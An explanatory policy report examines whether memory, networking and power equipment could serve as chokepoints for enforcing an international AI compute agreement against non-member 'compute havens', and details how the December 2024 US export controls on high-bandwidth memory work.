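# Memory, networking and power equipment as chokepoints for AI data centers

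## What does an AI data center need besides logic chips?

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. The 96 that Epoch AI, a research group, tracks have a combined power capacity of 19.6 gigawatts (GW), compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 GW. The best-known parts are the logic chips, the processors that do the calculations. To be useful, each one also needs fast memory next to it, switches and optical links to join it to thousands of others, and heavy electrical equipment connecting it to a power plant.

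Only a handful of firms make some of these parts, so a government that wanted to stop a data center might try to withhold one. No agreement among states to limit AI computing is in force yet. If there were one, the states that joined it, called the member coalition here, might withhold goods from a compute haven, which is a state outside the agreement, or defying it, that hosts computing the agreement would restrict. Whether the coalition could stop a haven by withholding parts depends first on what each part does and how it reaches the site.

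### From memory to fiber

Data centers usually buy logic chips as part of an accelerator, a finished package most often called a GPU (graphics processing unit). An accelerator holds one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each stack is a pile of memory dies with tiny wires running vertically through it. The stacks and logic dies sit side by side on another slab of silicon, the interposer, whose thousands of short connections carry far more data than an ordinary circuit board can. For example, according to Epoch AI, the Blackwell accelerator from market leader NVIDIA joins two large logic dies to eight stacks of HBM.

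AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) compares HBM to a factory's stockroom and conveyor belt, because it both stores data and delivers it. If the data arrives slowly, the arithmetic units sit idle. A chip maker without HBM can use ordinary memory and accept the slowdown. Epoch AI thinks the Chinese firm Huawei did this with its Ascend 950PR, which has half the memory bandwidth of the earlier Ascend 910C.

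The largest AI models don't fit in one accelerator's memory. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up 500 gigabytes even at half a byte per parameter, and NVIDIA's newest accelerator, Rubin, has 288 gigabytes of HBM. Builders therefore connect dozens or hundreds of accelerators through a scale-up network, which lets them act as one machine. In NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, a cabinet of 72 accelerators, this network consists of nine trays of switches and 5,000 copper cables. Copper works only over short distances at the network's speeds, and NVIDIA's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories* attributes the pressure to fit more accelerators into each rack to this limit.

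Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of accelerators, so the racks must also be connected to each other, through the scale-out network. Data leaves the accelerator through a network card and travels down a cable to a switch, a box whose central chip (the switch silicon) forwards each packet of data to the right port. A switch has a limited number of ports, often 64, so large clusters arrange their switches in layers. Racks plug into "leaf" switches, leaf switches plug into "spine" switches, and in the biggest clusters the spine switches plug into a third layer. Without the scale-out network, each rack can still answer users' questions with its own copy of a model, but the racks can't work together closely to train one.

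Links between racks can run for hundreds of meters, and links that long need optical fiber. Switches and network cards use electrical signals, so every fiber link needs an optical transceiver at each end, a small module that plugs into a port and converts electrical signals to light and back. Without transceivers, a large switch can connect only to equipment within reach of a short copper cable.

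An accelerator's links carry much less data the farther they reach. According to NVIDIA, one Rubin accelerator exchanges 19.2 terabytes per second with its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM), 3 with the rest of its rack and 0.45 with everything outside the rack.

### From the power plant to the rack

A data center gets electricity from the grid, from generators on the site, or from both. Grid power for a large site commonly arrives at 230 or 345 kilovolts (kV), which is too high for anything in the building to use directly. The site therefore cannot use grid power without a large power transformer, a custom-built unit the size of a small house that lowers the voltage. *Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026), a report by power engineers on big electricity users, gives the usual output as 11 to 15 kV.

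The power then passes through switchgear, which consists of heavy circuit breakers and the relays that trip them. A large site cannot run safely without switchgear, which lets an operator connect or isolate one part of the site at a time so that a short circuit in one hall does not black out the others or start a fire. Smaller transformers lower the voltage again to around 400 volts, and enclosed metal bars called busways carry the current to the racks. Inside each rack, power supplies convert it from alternating current to 54 volts of direct current, and converters beside the chips lower the voltage once more.

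Some of the equipment in this chain is optional. Most data centers have an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a bank of batteries that supplies power for a minute or more until backup generators start. Meier and colleagues explain that AI training sites often leave out the UPS for their computing equipment because a training run saves its state at intervals and can restart from the last save. These sites lose some work in a power failure, but the batteries would cost more than that work is worth. A site that serves paying customers around the clock has much less freedom to leave out the UPS.

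Nearly all of the electricity a data center uses ends up as heat. Liquid carries the heat from the chips to a heat exchanger and then to coolers outdoors, and if the flow stops, the computers have to shut down. CIGRE USNC (2025), the US committee of an international association of grid engineers, estimates that cooling equipment uses between 5% and 30% of a data center's power.

### A site of 100 megawatts

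This section uses a site that draws about 100 megawatts (MW) to illustrate the quantities needed. Such a site can hold 512 of NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 racks, each with 72 Blackwell Ultra accelerators. The Vera Rubin rack has since gone into full production, but the example uses the GB300 because Cisco (2026), a maker of network equipment, has published a detailed parts list for GB300 clusters of up to 512 racks.

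If each rack draws 132 kilowatts (kW), the 512 racks draw 67.6 MW. That is the rack rating of a prefabricated AI data center module in Schneider Electric's *The hidden power infrastructure behind AI* (2026). The figure looks right for this rack because slides from a hardware dealer, M Computers' *Advancements in AI Factory with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra* (2025), list eight power shelves of 33 kW. Four shelves supply exactly 132 kW, which would leave the other four as spares. CIGRE USNC estimates that servers take about 60% of a data center's power and storage and networking about 5% each, so storage and networking add another 11.3 MW.

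The computing equipment therefore needs 78.9 MW. Cooling and electrical losses add to this. Across the sites that Epoch AI tracks, the whole facility needs 1.3 times the power of its computing equipment, which brings the total to 102 MW. This multiplier is the least certain number in the calculation. Meier and colleagues cite 1.09 for Google's own data centers and about 1.56 for the industry average, which would put the total for the same racks between 86 and 123 MW.

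| Input | Amount | Basis | How it reaches the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 36,864 | 72 per rack | In the rack |
| HBM stacks | about 295,000 | 8 per accelerator | In the accelerator |
| Scale-up switch trays | 4,608 | 9 per rack | In the rack |
| Scale-out switches | about 4,750 | 4,160 between accelerators, the rest for storage and management | Separate order |
| Optical transceivers, 800 gigabits per second | about 242,000 | 6 per accelerator, plus storage and management | Separate order |
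| Main transformers | 2 of about 110 MVA | One can carry the site, one is spare | Separate order |
| Generating capacity | about 100 MW, or 4 gas turbines of 34 MW | Three turbines carry the site, one is spare | Separate order, or the grid |

The transceiver count is so high because Cisco's design for a cluster this large has three layers of switches. The network therefore needs three links per accelerator, one from rack to leaf, one from leaf to spine, and one from spine to the top layer. Each link has a transceiver at both ends, which makes six per accelerator, or about 221,000 for 36,864 accelerators. The storage and management networks bring the total to 242,000, and slower modules add about 27,000 more.

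The AI campus at Abilene, Texas, is the best guide to the electrical equipment. Mortenson's *Abilene Data Center Development*, an account by the builder, describes a substation that handles 1 GW with five main transformers and has a spare in service, so one unit can carry 200 MW or more. A 100 MW site could run on a single transformer, and a careful builder would order two. Makers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA), a unit that includes current that does no useful work; the 110 MVA in the table assumes that 95% of the flow is useful. A site of this size normally gets its own connection to the high-voltage grid. PJM's *Dominion Local Plan* (2025), a planning document from the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, includes a new 230 kV substation for a Virginia data center complex with a projected load of 111 MW. The smaller transformers inside the site must together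 handle the same 100 MW again.

The turbine figure also comes from Abilene. Its developer, Crusoe, ordered 29 truck-sized gas turbines with a combined capacity of nearly 1 GW, or about 34 MW each, according to *Stargate Abilene*, a profile by Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects. Three of them would only just cover the site's peak demand. Epoch AI estimates that average draw is typically 60–80% of capacity, but the equipment has to cope with the peak, and during training a rack can jump from about 30% of its full power to 100% within milliseconds.

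The accelerator count could be off by nearly a factor of two. NVIDIA puts 40,000 Rubin accelerators in a 100 MW site, which would take 320,000 stacks of HBM at eight per accelerator. That figure relies on software that shifts unused power from one rack to another, which works best when the site is answering users' requests. A Vera Rubin rack can draw up to 227 kW. If the builder reserved that much for every rack, the 67.6 MW would feed fewer than 300 racks, or about 21,000 accelerators. A site built only for training would probably hold between 21,000 and 40,000.

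The switch count is an even rougher estimate. For a cluster of 9,216 accelerators, Cisco lists 1,040 switches in a three-layer compute network, while NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* lists 216 in two layers. The figure of 4,750 is therefore not the minimum number of switches the site needs to operate.

### Parts inside the box and parts on the order form

Cisco's parts list shows the rack as a single item. The HBM, scale-up switches, network cards and rack power supplies come inside it, so the buyer doesn't order them separately. Scale-out switches, transceivers and cables are listed separately. Transformers, switchgear and turbines are not on the list because the site's developer or the local utility orders them from other companies.

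This difference determines which buyers a coalition would have to refuse. Accelerator makers buy the HBM, so a coalition can deny memory to a haven that buys finished racks only by denying it the accelerators. Withholding loose stacks hurts a haven only if it makes its own accelerators or buys them from a country that cannot get HBM elsewhere. AI Frontiers points out that the US controls of December 2024 restricted loose stacks, in order to slow China's own chip production, but not HBM already built into AI chips.

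The coalition can directly refuse to sell the haven any input that is bought separately, and the refusal still matters after the accelerators have arrived. A haven that had stockpiled, smuggled or built its own racks would still need switches to connect them and a transformer or generators to power them. But inputs bought separately are also easier to substitute. Cisco's own design lets the builder choose switches with either Cisco's or NVIDIA's silicon, whereas nobody swaps the memory in a finished accelerator.

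The boundary also shifts between product generations. NVIDIA now sells a switch with the optics built into the switch package, which removes the need for plug-in transceivers at that end of the link, and it plans scale-up networks that join eight racks partly by optical links. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 already spreads one scale-up network across 16 racks. Power equipment is moving the opposite way, because NVIDIA wants future sites to convert the incoming supply to 800 volts of direct current before it reaches the computer hall. That would take the conversion out of the rack, and the site's builder would have to order another large piece of equipment.

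## When can a scarce input be used to enforce an AI agreement?

A scarce input gives the member coalition leverage over a compute haven only if suppliers can refuse the haven in particular and the haven can't buy elsewhere. A shortage alone delays every buyer. If the whole world waits three years for a large power transformer, the haven also gets one after three years, or sooner if it pays more.

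Neither condition depends on a shortage. A sole supplier with idle factories can turn a customer away as easily as one with a full order book. In a shortage, the supplier loses less revenue by refusing the haven, because another customer will buy the equipment. But shortages also raise prices, which attracts new manufacturers, some of whom may be outside the coalition.

A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that they, or their governments, can deny the product to a buyer. An enforcement lever is an input that, if denied, would harm a haven enough, and soon enough, to change its behavior. A chokepoint need not be a lever. For example, the coalition might control every maker of a part that the haven buys only once in twenty years.

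### Where chokepoints get their power

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) gives the best-known account of chokepoints. Businesses tend to build international networks around a few hubs because hubs are efficient. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, the service that banks use to send each other payment instructions. By 2016 it carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year for some 11,000 institutions. To use a hub like this as a chokepoint, a state needs jurisdiction over the hub and domestic laws that can compel it to act. If several states share control, they have to coordinate. SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels, so Farrell and Newman think the United States can cut a country off from it only while US allies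 agree. They think the United States can watch internet traffic without its allies' help but lacks the domestic institutions to cut other states off from the internet.

These conditions also apply to AI hardware, but the theory fits hardware less well than it fits banking. A bank stays with SWIFT because all the other banks use it, and leaving makes sense only if many leave together. A buyer of transformers can switch suppliers alone, since any unit with the right ratings will do. Farrell and Newman set aside commodities that have many suppliers and need no network infrastructure. They see anecdotal signs of chokepoints in global supply chains, but those chokepoints hold mostly because the products are hard to make. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a bargaining advantage over others "in a contained system", which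 excludes a haven with a willing supplier outside the coalition.

The main criticism of using a chokepoint is that doing so drives the target to build a substitute. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected lopsided networks to even out over time as other countries filled the gaps. Farrell and Newman argue instead that such networks reinforce themselves in the short to medium term, though they accept that the networks may change in the longer term.

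Some of this history supports the critics. Before the First World War, Britain dominated the world's undersea telegraph cables, and Germany responded by trying to develop wireless. SWIFT itself began as a way to avoid a possible chokepoint. European and American banks worried about becoming dependent on a messaging system that belonged to the bank now called Citibank, so they founded SWIFT in 1973, although Citibank had not cut anyone off. The first SWIFT message was sent in 1977.

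The critics are probably right that chokepoints weaken over time, so a chokepoint's value to an AI agreement depends on how quickly that happens. One that a haven needs ten years to get around could still be very useful. But an agreement deters havens only if they know the penalties in advance, and havens that know the penalties have a reason to start developing substitutes before the coalition withholds anything.

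### Six tests for an enforcement lever

Six questions help to separate levers from mere chokepoints.

1. Concentration: how much of the supply do coalition members control? One seller outside the coalition can undo the denial if it can make enough, so where the suppliers are matters as much as how many there are. A coalition designed around chips may have the wrong members for other inputs. For example, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a joint project to build human-level AI whose members would include the United States, four close allies, and countries essential to making semiconductors, such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Those countries might not control the supply of transformers or gas turbines.
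2. Substitutes: could the haven use another product, an older one, or one it makes itself? The substitute doesn't have to be good. A haven could put up with a slower or more expensive data center, as Huawei seems to have put up with slower memory.
3. Time: how long does the denial take to hurt? If the haven can finish a forbidden project in six months, a refusal that starts to hurt after two years is no use.
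4. Tracing: can the coalition find out where the goods went? The main transformers for a 100 MW site would be hard to hide, but smugglers could send its optical transceivers through third countries in ordinary parcels.
5. Harm to civilians: who else in the haven depends on the input? Hospitals and waterworks need transformers and switchgear. Few of them need the fastest optical transceivers.
6. Cost to the coalition: what would members lose? Their firms lose sales, their governments pay for enforcement, and the haven may retaliate by withholding something that members need. Friendly countries may object too. Farrell and Newman recall that when the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, with penalties that reached foreign firms, France's finance minister complained that America was not the world's "economic policeman".

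An input can't be used to enforce an agreement if its supply isn't concentrated or if it has good substitutes, because the haven will either get it anyway or manage without it. Harm to civilians and cost to the coalition are matters of degree, and a coalition that feared human extinction would tolerate far more of both than one worried about ordinary misuse of AI.

The tests also conflict. Every data center needs electrical equipment, but so does everyone else in the country, so withholding it would also harm civilians. Withholding specialized parts would spare civilians, but many of those parts are small enough to smuggle.

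### Stock and flow

Denying an input stops new deliveries, the flow. It removes nothing that the haven has already installed, the stock.

The existing stock of chips can be dangerous on its own. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement that would ban training runs of more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. They calculate that 16 of NVIDIA's H100 accelerators, an older model, would take two years to reach this limit.

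Even if the 36,864 accelerators in the example 100 MW site were no faster than H100s, they would have 2,304 times the computing power of that group of 16 and would reach the limit in under eight hours. This assumes that the accelerators run at half their top speed throughout, which is optimistic for such a large cluster, but even a run ten times slower would take only about three days. A coalition that started withholding parts after the site was running would be much too late to prevent the first forbidden run.

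The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, expects non-members' supply of useful chips to shrink as the chips break down and become obsolete. Breakdowns would certainly reduce the haven's computing power, though perhaps slowly. If, hypothetically, a tenth of the remaining accelerators failed each year, 73% would be left after three years. Obsolescence would help the coalition less. Old chips are a disadvantage when competing with firms that have new ones, but they run as fast as before, so the haven could still use them to exceed a fixed limit.

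Better algorithms could more than make up for the broken chips. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the number of operations needed to reach a given AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that trend continued inside the haven while it lost a tenth of its chips annually, its effective computing power would grow 2.7-fold a year (3 × 0.9). A haven working alone would probably progress more slowly, since the trend reflects the work of the whole field. MIRI thinks a state with few chips would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's hardware advantage.

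Withholding parts is therefore most effective against a haven that is still building. Once a site is finished, withholding affects only what the site uses up, such as fuel and spare parts. How soon that matters depends on how long the equipment lasts and how much the haven has stored. Advance notice also helps the haven here, because it can stockpile.

The draft agreement deals with existing chips in other ways. Members would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into declared facilities that inspectors can monitor. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender its clusters or make them permanently inoperable before it left. A state that never joined would have none of these obligations. To remove that state's chips without its consent, members would rely on what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include sabotage,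 seizure and military strikes.

### What the proposals would withhold

Published proposals for international AI agreements mostly focus on chips. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) proposes an organization that would certify countries, rather than companies, as regulating AI properly. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified ones. They could also refuse to export "AI inputs" to uncertified countries, and the paper's example is specialized chips. However, Trager and colleagues point out that existing export control groups already cover some general-purpose goods, including certain chemicals and laboratory equipment. Governments could presumably treat network switches the same way.

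Trager and colleagues' ideas about enforcement apply to any input. Existing export control groups have a "no undercut" policy, under which members don't sell to a buyer that another member has refused. Trager and colleagues suggest going further and certifying a country only if its own laws impose the trade restrictions. A country that kept selling to a haven would then risk losing its own access to AI goods. This helps with the free-rider problem, in which each member hopes another will bear the cost of punishing an offender.

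The departure of a key state could set off a cascade that weakens or ends the agreement. This danger is greater when only a few countries make the input. If three countries made the world's entire supply and one of them left, a haven outside the agreement could buy from it.

The draft by Scher and colleagues is more specific. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, whose members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines for making them, to anyone outside it. Members could sell outsiders other chips made with a 28-nanometer or finer process only if the coalition's technical body authorized and tracked the sale. That class is broad enough to include the main processors in modern phones and laptops. It would also include the memory dies in HBM and the chips in modern network switches, because manufacturers make both with processes finer than 28 nanometers. The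 export rules don't specify whether selling a finished switch counts as selling the chip inside it.

The draft also has a wider term, "AI hardware", which includes networking equipment, power supplies and cooling equipment. This term appears in the provisions on switching off, giving up and destroying hardware, but not in the export rules. The draft would therefore let members bomb a haven's cooling equipment, though its export rules would not have stopped them from selling it. The export rules don't mention transformers or gas turbines either, but members could still withhold them under a general provision for trade restrictions and sanctions, which would normally come before any use of force.

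Later publications haven't filled this gap. In a post about states that stay outside the agreement, MIRI mentions restrictions on "inputs and raw materials for the AI supply chain" without naming any. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) is an informal, much shorter account of the 2025 text. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published a later version under the same title in July. They still think the proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they see no political will to do so.

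Chips are a good input to start with. Scher and colleagues note that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the most advanced lithography machines and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips. AI chips are also easy to tell apart from other chips, so monitoring them would do little damage elsewhere. Withholding other inputs matters mainly if chip controls fail and a haven gets its chips through smuggling, stockpiling or its own production.

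Ordinary sanctions might not be enough at that point. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear program after the country withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. General sanctions work only if the government decides that the project isn't worth the harm they cause. Withholding a part that the project physically needs could slow even a government willing to accept that harm, which is the main reason to look for such parts among data center inputs.

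### The Montreal Protocol as a precedent

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows that a treaty can restrict trade with countries that haven't joined. Under the current text of its trade rules, *Article 4*, published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), members had to ban imports of the first group of controlled chemicals from non-members starting in January 1990, and exports to them starting in January 1993. That group includes the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The original export rule, also published by UNEP, applied only to developing countries that had joined. Later versions covered all members and more chemicals.

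Members also had to list products that contain the chemicals, and those that didn't object to the list had to ban imports of the products from non-members. For goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, the protocol only required members to study whether a ban was feasible. Such goods would be hard to identify at a border. Trager and colleagues' import ban would face the same difficulty, because a product designed with an uncertified country's AI may show no sign of it. *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer*, a chapter by the WTO Secretariat, describes mandatory import and export licenses for the chemicals themselves, which give governments a record of shipments.

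A non-member can escape the bans on trade in the chemicals if it supplies data and a meeting of the members finds it in full compliance. A similar provision would suit an AI agreement well, letting a haven end the denial by accepting limits and inspections without signing the agreement. Scher and colleagues also suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by their agreement without formally becoming a party.

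Trager and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their aims. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because governments may put trade rules mostly into treaties they already intend to enforce.

The comparison with AI is imperfect in several ways. The protocol bans exports of the harmful chemicals themselves. Members only had to "discourage" exports of technology to produce or use the chemicals, as far as practicable, and stop offering new subsidies, credits and insurance for equipment and factories that would help produce them. A transformer or a network switch is more like the factory equipment than the chemical, so the protocol is a strong precedent for withholding AI chips but a much weaker one for withholding general-purpose equipment.

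CFCs also have to be replenished, unlike installed accelerators. Spray cans run out and leaking refrigerators need refilling, so an export ban soon affects people who depend on imports.

Substitutes help the Montreal Protocol but would undermine an AI agreement. The protocol exempts technology that promotes alternative chemicals from its limits on exports and aid, because replacing CFCs with something harmless serves the treaty's purpose. A haven that finds a replacement for a withheld switch or turbine can evade the AI agreement.

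Finally, a few countries that kept making CFCs would slow the ozone layer's recovery without undoing everyone else's work. But Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence, built anywhere, could kill everyone. By that standard, a trade ban that stopped nine out of ten havens would still fail.

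## What did the US restrict when it controlled high-bandwidth memory in December 2024?

On December 2, 2024, the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the restriction. It runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which set which civilian and dual-use goods need an export license. The memory control covers an input other than the logic chip, so a coalition planning to withhold such inputs from a compute haven could learn from how it works.

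Earlier US controls, which began in October 2022, covered advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. According to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, these controls barely restricted memory, and Chinese firms kept buying high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in massive volumes. Huawei could have the logic dies for its Ascend accelerators made in China and import the HBM, most notably from Samsung.

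In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security said it acted because Chinese AI chips relied on imported HBM, and cutting it off would slow China's attempts to make such chips at home. Companies had until December 31, 2024 to comply with the memory provisions.

### The density threshold

The rule added an entry numbered 3A090.c to the list of goods that can need a license. The entry covers HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter (GB/s/mm²). An exporter calculates it with one division:

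density = bandwidth in GB/s ÷ area of the stack or package in mm²

If a stack has its own package, both figures refer to the package. The Bureau of Industry and Security said that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit. The entry also covers memory above the limit that doesn't follow the industry's HBM standards.

A limit on bandwidth alone would be easier to get around than a limit on bandwidth density. If the rule had covered only stacks faster than 200 GB/s, a maker could have sold stacks with half the area and half the speed, and the chip designer could have put twice as many beside the processor. The bureau chose density because this workaround would cost little extra, and halving both bandwidth and area leaves the density unchanged.

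The first two generations of HBM show how a limit on bandwidth per stack differs from a limit on bandwidth density. AnandTech's *JEDEC Publishes HBM2 Specification as Samsung Begins Mass Production of Chips* gives the dimensions of SK hynix's stacks. An HBM1 stack delivered 128 GB/s from 39.94 mm², and an HBM2 stack delivered 256 GB/s from 91.99 mm². A limit of 200 GB/s per stack would not have covered HBM1, even though two HBM1 stacks match the bandwidth of one HBM2 stack and take up less room. HBM1 has the higher bandwidth density, at 3.2 GB/s per mm² against 2.8 for HBM2. Bandwidth density does not account for capacity, and an HBM2 stack held four times as much data.

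Ordinary memory is far below the limit. SK hynix's *An in Depth Study of HBM* gives a bandwidth of 56 GB/s for a GDDR6 chip, the kind used in graphics cards. That chip would need a license under this entry only if it were smaller than 28 mm².

A second threshold, 3.3 GB/s/mm², decides whether a stack can qualify for an exception to the license requirement.

| Memory | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Density (GB/s/mm²) | Below 3.3? |
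|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM1 | 128 | 40 | 3.2 | Yes |
| HBM2 | 256 | 92 | 2.8 | Yes |
| Faster HBM2 | 307 | 92 (assumed) | 3.34 | No |
| HBM2E | 461 | 100–125 | 3.7–4.6 | No |
| HBM3 | 819 | 100–125 | 6.6–8.2 | No |
| HBM3E | more than 819 | 100–125 | more than 6.6 | No |

The areas in the last three rows are rough, based on the estimate for an HBM die in The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China*, which is also the source for HBM2E's bandwidth. The HBM3 bandwidth comes from Tom's Hardware's *SK Hynix Samples 24GB HBM3 Modules*. The uncertainty about area doesn't matter for HBM3, because a stack delivering 819 GB/s would have to cover 248 mm², about twice the upper estimate, to bring its bandwidth density down to 3.3 GB/s per mm². HBM3E is faster, so its stack would have to be even larger.

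US officials told CSIS that they meant to let China keep buying HBM2 under strict checks. But the 307 GB/s version of HBM2 is about 1% above the license exception's cutoff of 3.3 GB/s per mm², and a package just over 1 mm² larger would bring it under. CSIS describes 3.3 as the point where country-wide controls begin, but they legally begin at 2. Sellers of memory between those two figures can avoid the license requirement only by meeting the exception's conditions.

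### Licenses and the exception

Sellers can still apply for a license, but the bureau will normally refuse if the buyer is a company based in a listed country (a "presumption of denial"). It will normally approve a license if the HBM is going into a listed country but the company receiving it and that company's ultimate parent are based elsewhere (a "presumption of approval"). A US chip company's own plant in China would qualify for this.

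The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* sets out when a seller can export the memory without applying for a license. The memory's density must be below 3.3, and the seller must be based in the United States or a partner country such as South Korea. The chip's designer must buy the memory without going through a distributor, and the seller must ship it directly to the site that will package it with the chip. A packaging site in a listed country doesn't qualify if the same facility makes advanced chips. The finished product generally has to stay below the performance limits for AI chips, so the exception is little use to anyone building powerful accelerators.

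The exception also requires companies to account for the stacks. A packaging company from the United States or a partner country must confirm in writing that it packaged the memory and sent it to the designer. Any other packager must return the finished chips to the seller, which counts the stacks inside before passing the chips on. If the count differs from the number shipped by more than 1%, the seller must stop shipping HBM to that designer or packager until it resolves the discrepancy. For example, shipments would stop if a seller sent 10,000 stacks and got back chips containing 9,850, a gap of 1.5%. A seller that can't resolve the gap must report it to the bureau within 60 days of finding it. A coalition could use the same method to trace other small parts built into larger products.

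### How a US rule reaches Korean factories

Two South Korean companies, SK hynix and Samsung, and one US company, Micron, dominate the HBM market. US law applies to Micron directly. To cover the South Korean companies, the bureau used a foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or tools.

Under the rule, chips from a foreign plant can be subject to the US Export Administration Regulations if a major component of the plant, such as a piece of production equipment, is the product of certain US technology or software. CSIS reports that SK hynix and Samsung make all of their chips with US equipment. Their HBM therefore needs a US license to go to China, even if it ships directly from South Korea and contains no American parts. In a related provision, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumes that any integrated circuit in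 the world was made with at least one US tool, because these tools are so common in chip factories.

Farrell and Newman argued that a state needs jurisdiction over a hub to use it as a chokepoint. The United States gained jurisdiction over foreign memory factories because it supplied their machines. An AI coalition that included the United States could probably do the same, even if South Korea did not join.

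The threat works only on companies that the penalties would hurt. CSIS expects the rule's similar provisions on chipmaking tools to change the behavior of US and allied firms, which face legal and financial risks if caught, but it doesn't expect Chinese firms in China to comply. CSIS also suggests that South Korea's government may be comfortable with the US imposing the rule on South Korean toolmakers, since adopting equivalent controls itself might carry a greater risk of Chinese retaliation. Some governments might likewise cooperate more readily with an AI coalition if they didn't have to adopt the controls themselves.

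### The machines for making HBM

The memory control would lose its value if China could buy the equipment to make its own HBM. The same rule also controls 24 new types of chipmaking tools, according to slides from the Bureau of Industry and Security, and some of these tools are important for HBM.

Making the vertical wires in an HBM stack, called through-silicon vias, starts with etching deep, narrow holes in the silicon. The rule covers machines designed to etch holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 microns per minute, with the depth varying by no more than 2% across the wafer. A factory needs both that speed and that evenness for mass production. The rule also covers machines that later remove silicon from the back of the wafer to expose the ends of the wires.

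A broader control applies to factories in listed countries that make "advanced-node" chips. Sellers need a license to supply these factories with anything subject to the EAR for use in making chips. HBM is built from DRAM, which until December 2024 counted as advanced-node only if its circuits were fine enough. A factory could therefore avoid the control by stacking coarser dies. The new test covered DRAM with memory cells smaller than 0.0019 square microns, or with a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimeter. Stacking dies increases density because it adds capacity without using more area.

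These numbers turned out to be wrong. The Bureau of Industry and Security had relied on an industry roadmap, but real chips didn't match the roadmap's theoretical model, and the test missed some of the factories it was meant to cover. Six weeks later, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) changed the limits to 0.0026 square microns and 0.20 gigabits, and added any DRAM with more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die. A coalition that defines restricted goods by technical thresholds would need to be able to correct its mistakes this quickly.

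### Memory already packaged with a processor

Entry 3A090.c covers HBM sold on its own, including a stack attached to a logic die that only controls the memory. It excludes HBM packaged with a logic chip if the package's main function is processing, as in an accelerator.

The bureau reasons that other controls apply at this point. Entries 3A090.a and 3A090.b restrict finished chips based on their total processing performance and performance per unit of area. Whether an accelerator needs an export license therefore depends on its processor, not its HBM.

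This exclusion covers a lot of memory. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that HBM accounts for roughly half the cost of manufacturing an NVIDIA AI chip, according to CSIS.

### Who needs a license, and where

CSIS says the ban applies to Chinese companies wherever they operate. For example, it says neither Huawei in China nor its subsidiaries in Vietnam can buy advanced HBM. But much of the rule's preamble concerns shipments "to or within" Macau and Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

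Both descriptions are correct, because the rule created two requirements. The first is that anyone sending HBM to Macau or a D:5 country needs a license, whoever the buyer is. The second covers HBM sent to any other country for a company that is based in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is, such as Huawei's subsidiary in Vietnam. It applies only if the seller knows, or has reason to know, who the HBM is for. This second requirement appears later in the preamble and in the regulations themselves, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*.

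The regulations are less clear about how strictly the bureau reviews applications under the second requirement. The preamble points to the presumption of denial, but the regulations list all of 3A090 except powerful data center chips among the goods that get case-by-case review. Read literally, this would treat HBM for a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary more leniently than HBM for the parent, which is probably a drafting oversight.

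The bureau corrected entry 3A090 in February 2025, but most later changes concerned finished chips. It had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, in January 2025, and announced that May that it wouldn't enforce the rule. Exporters then wondered whether the older controls on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still applied to finished chips. The bureau confirmed that they did in guidance issued on May 31, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

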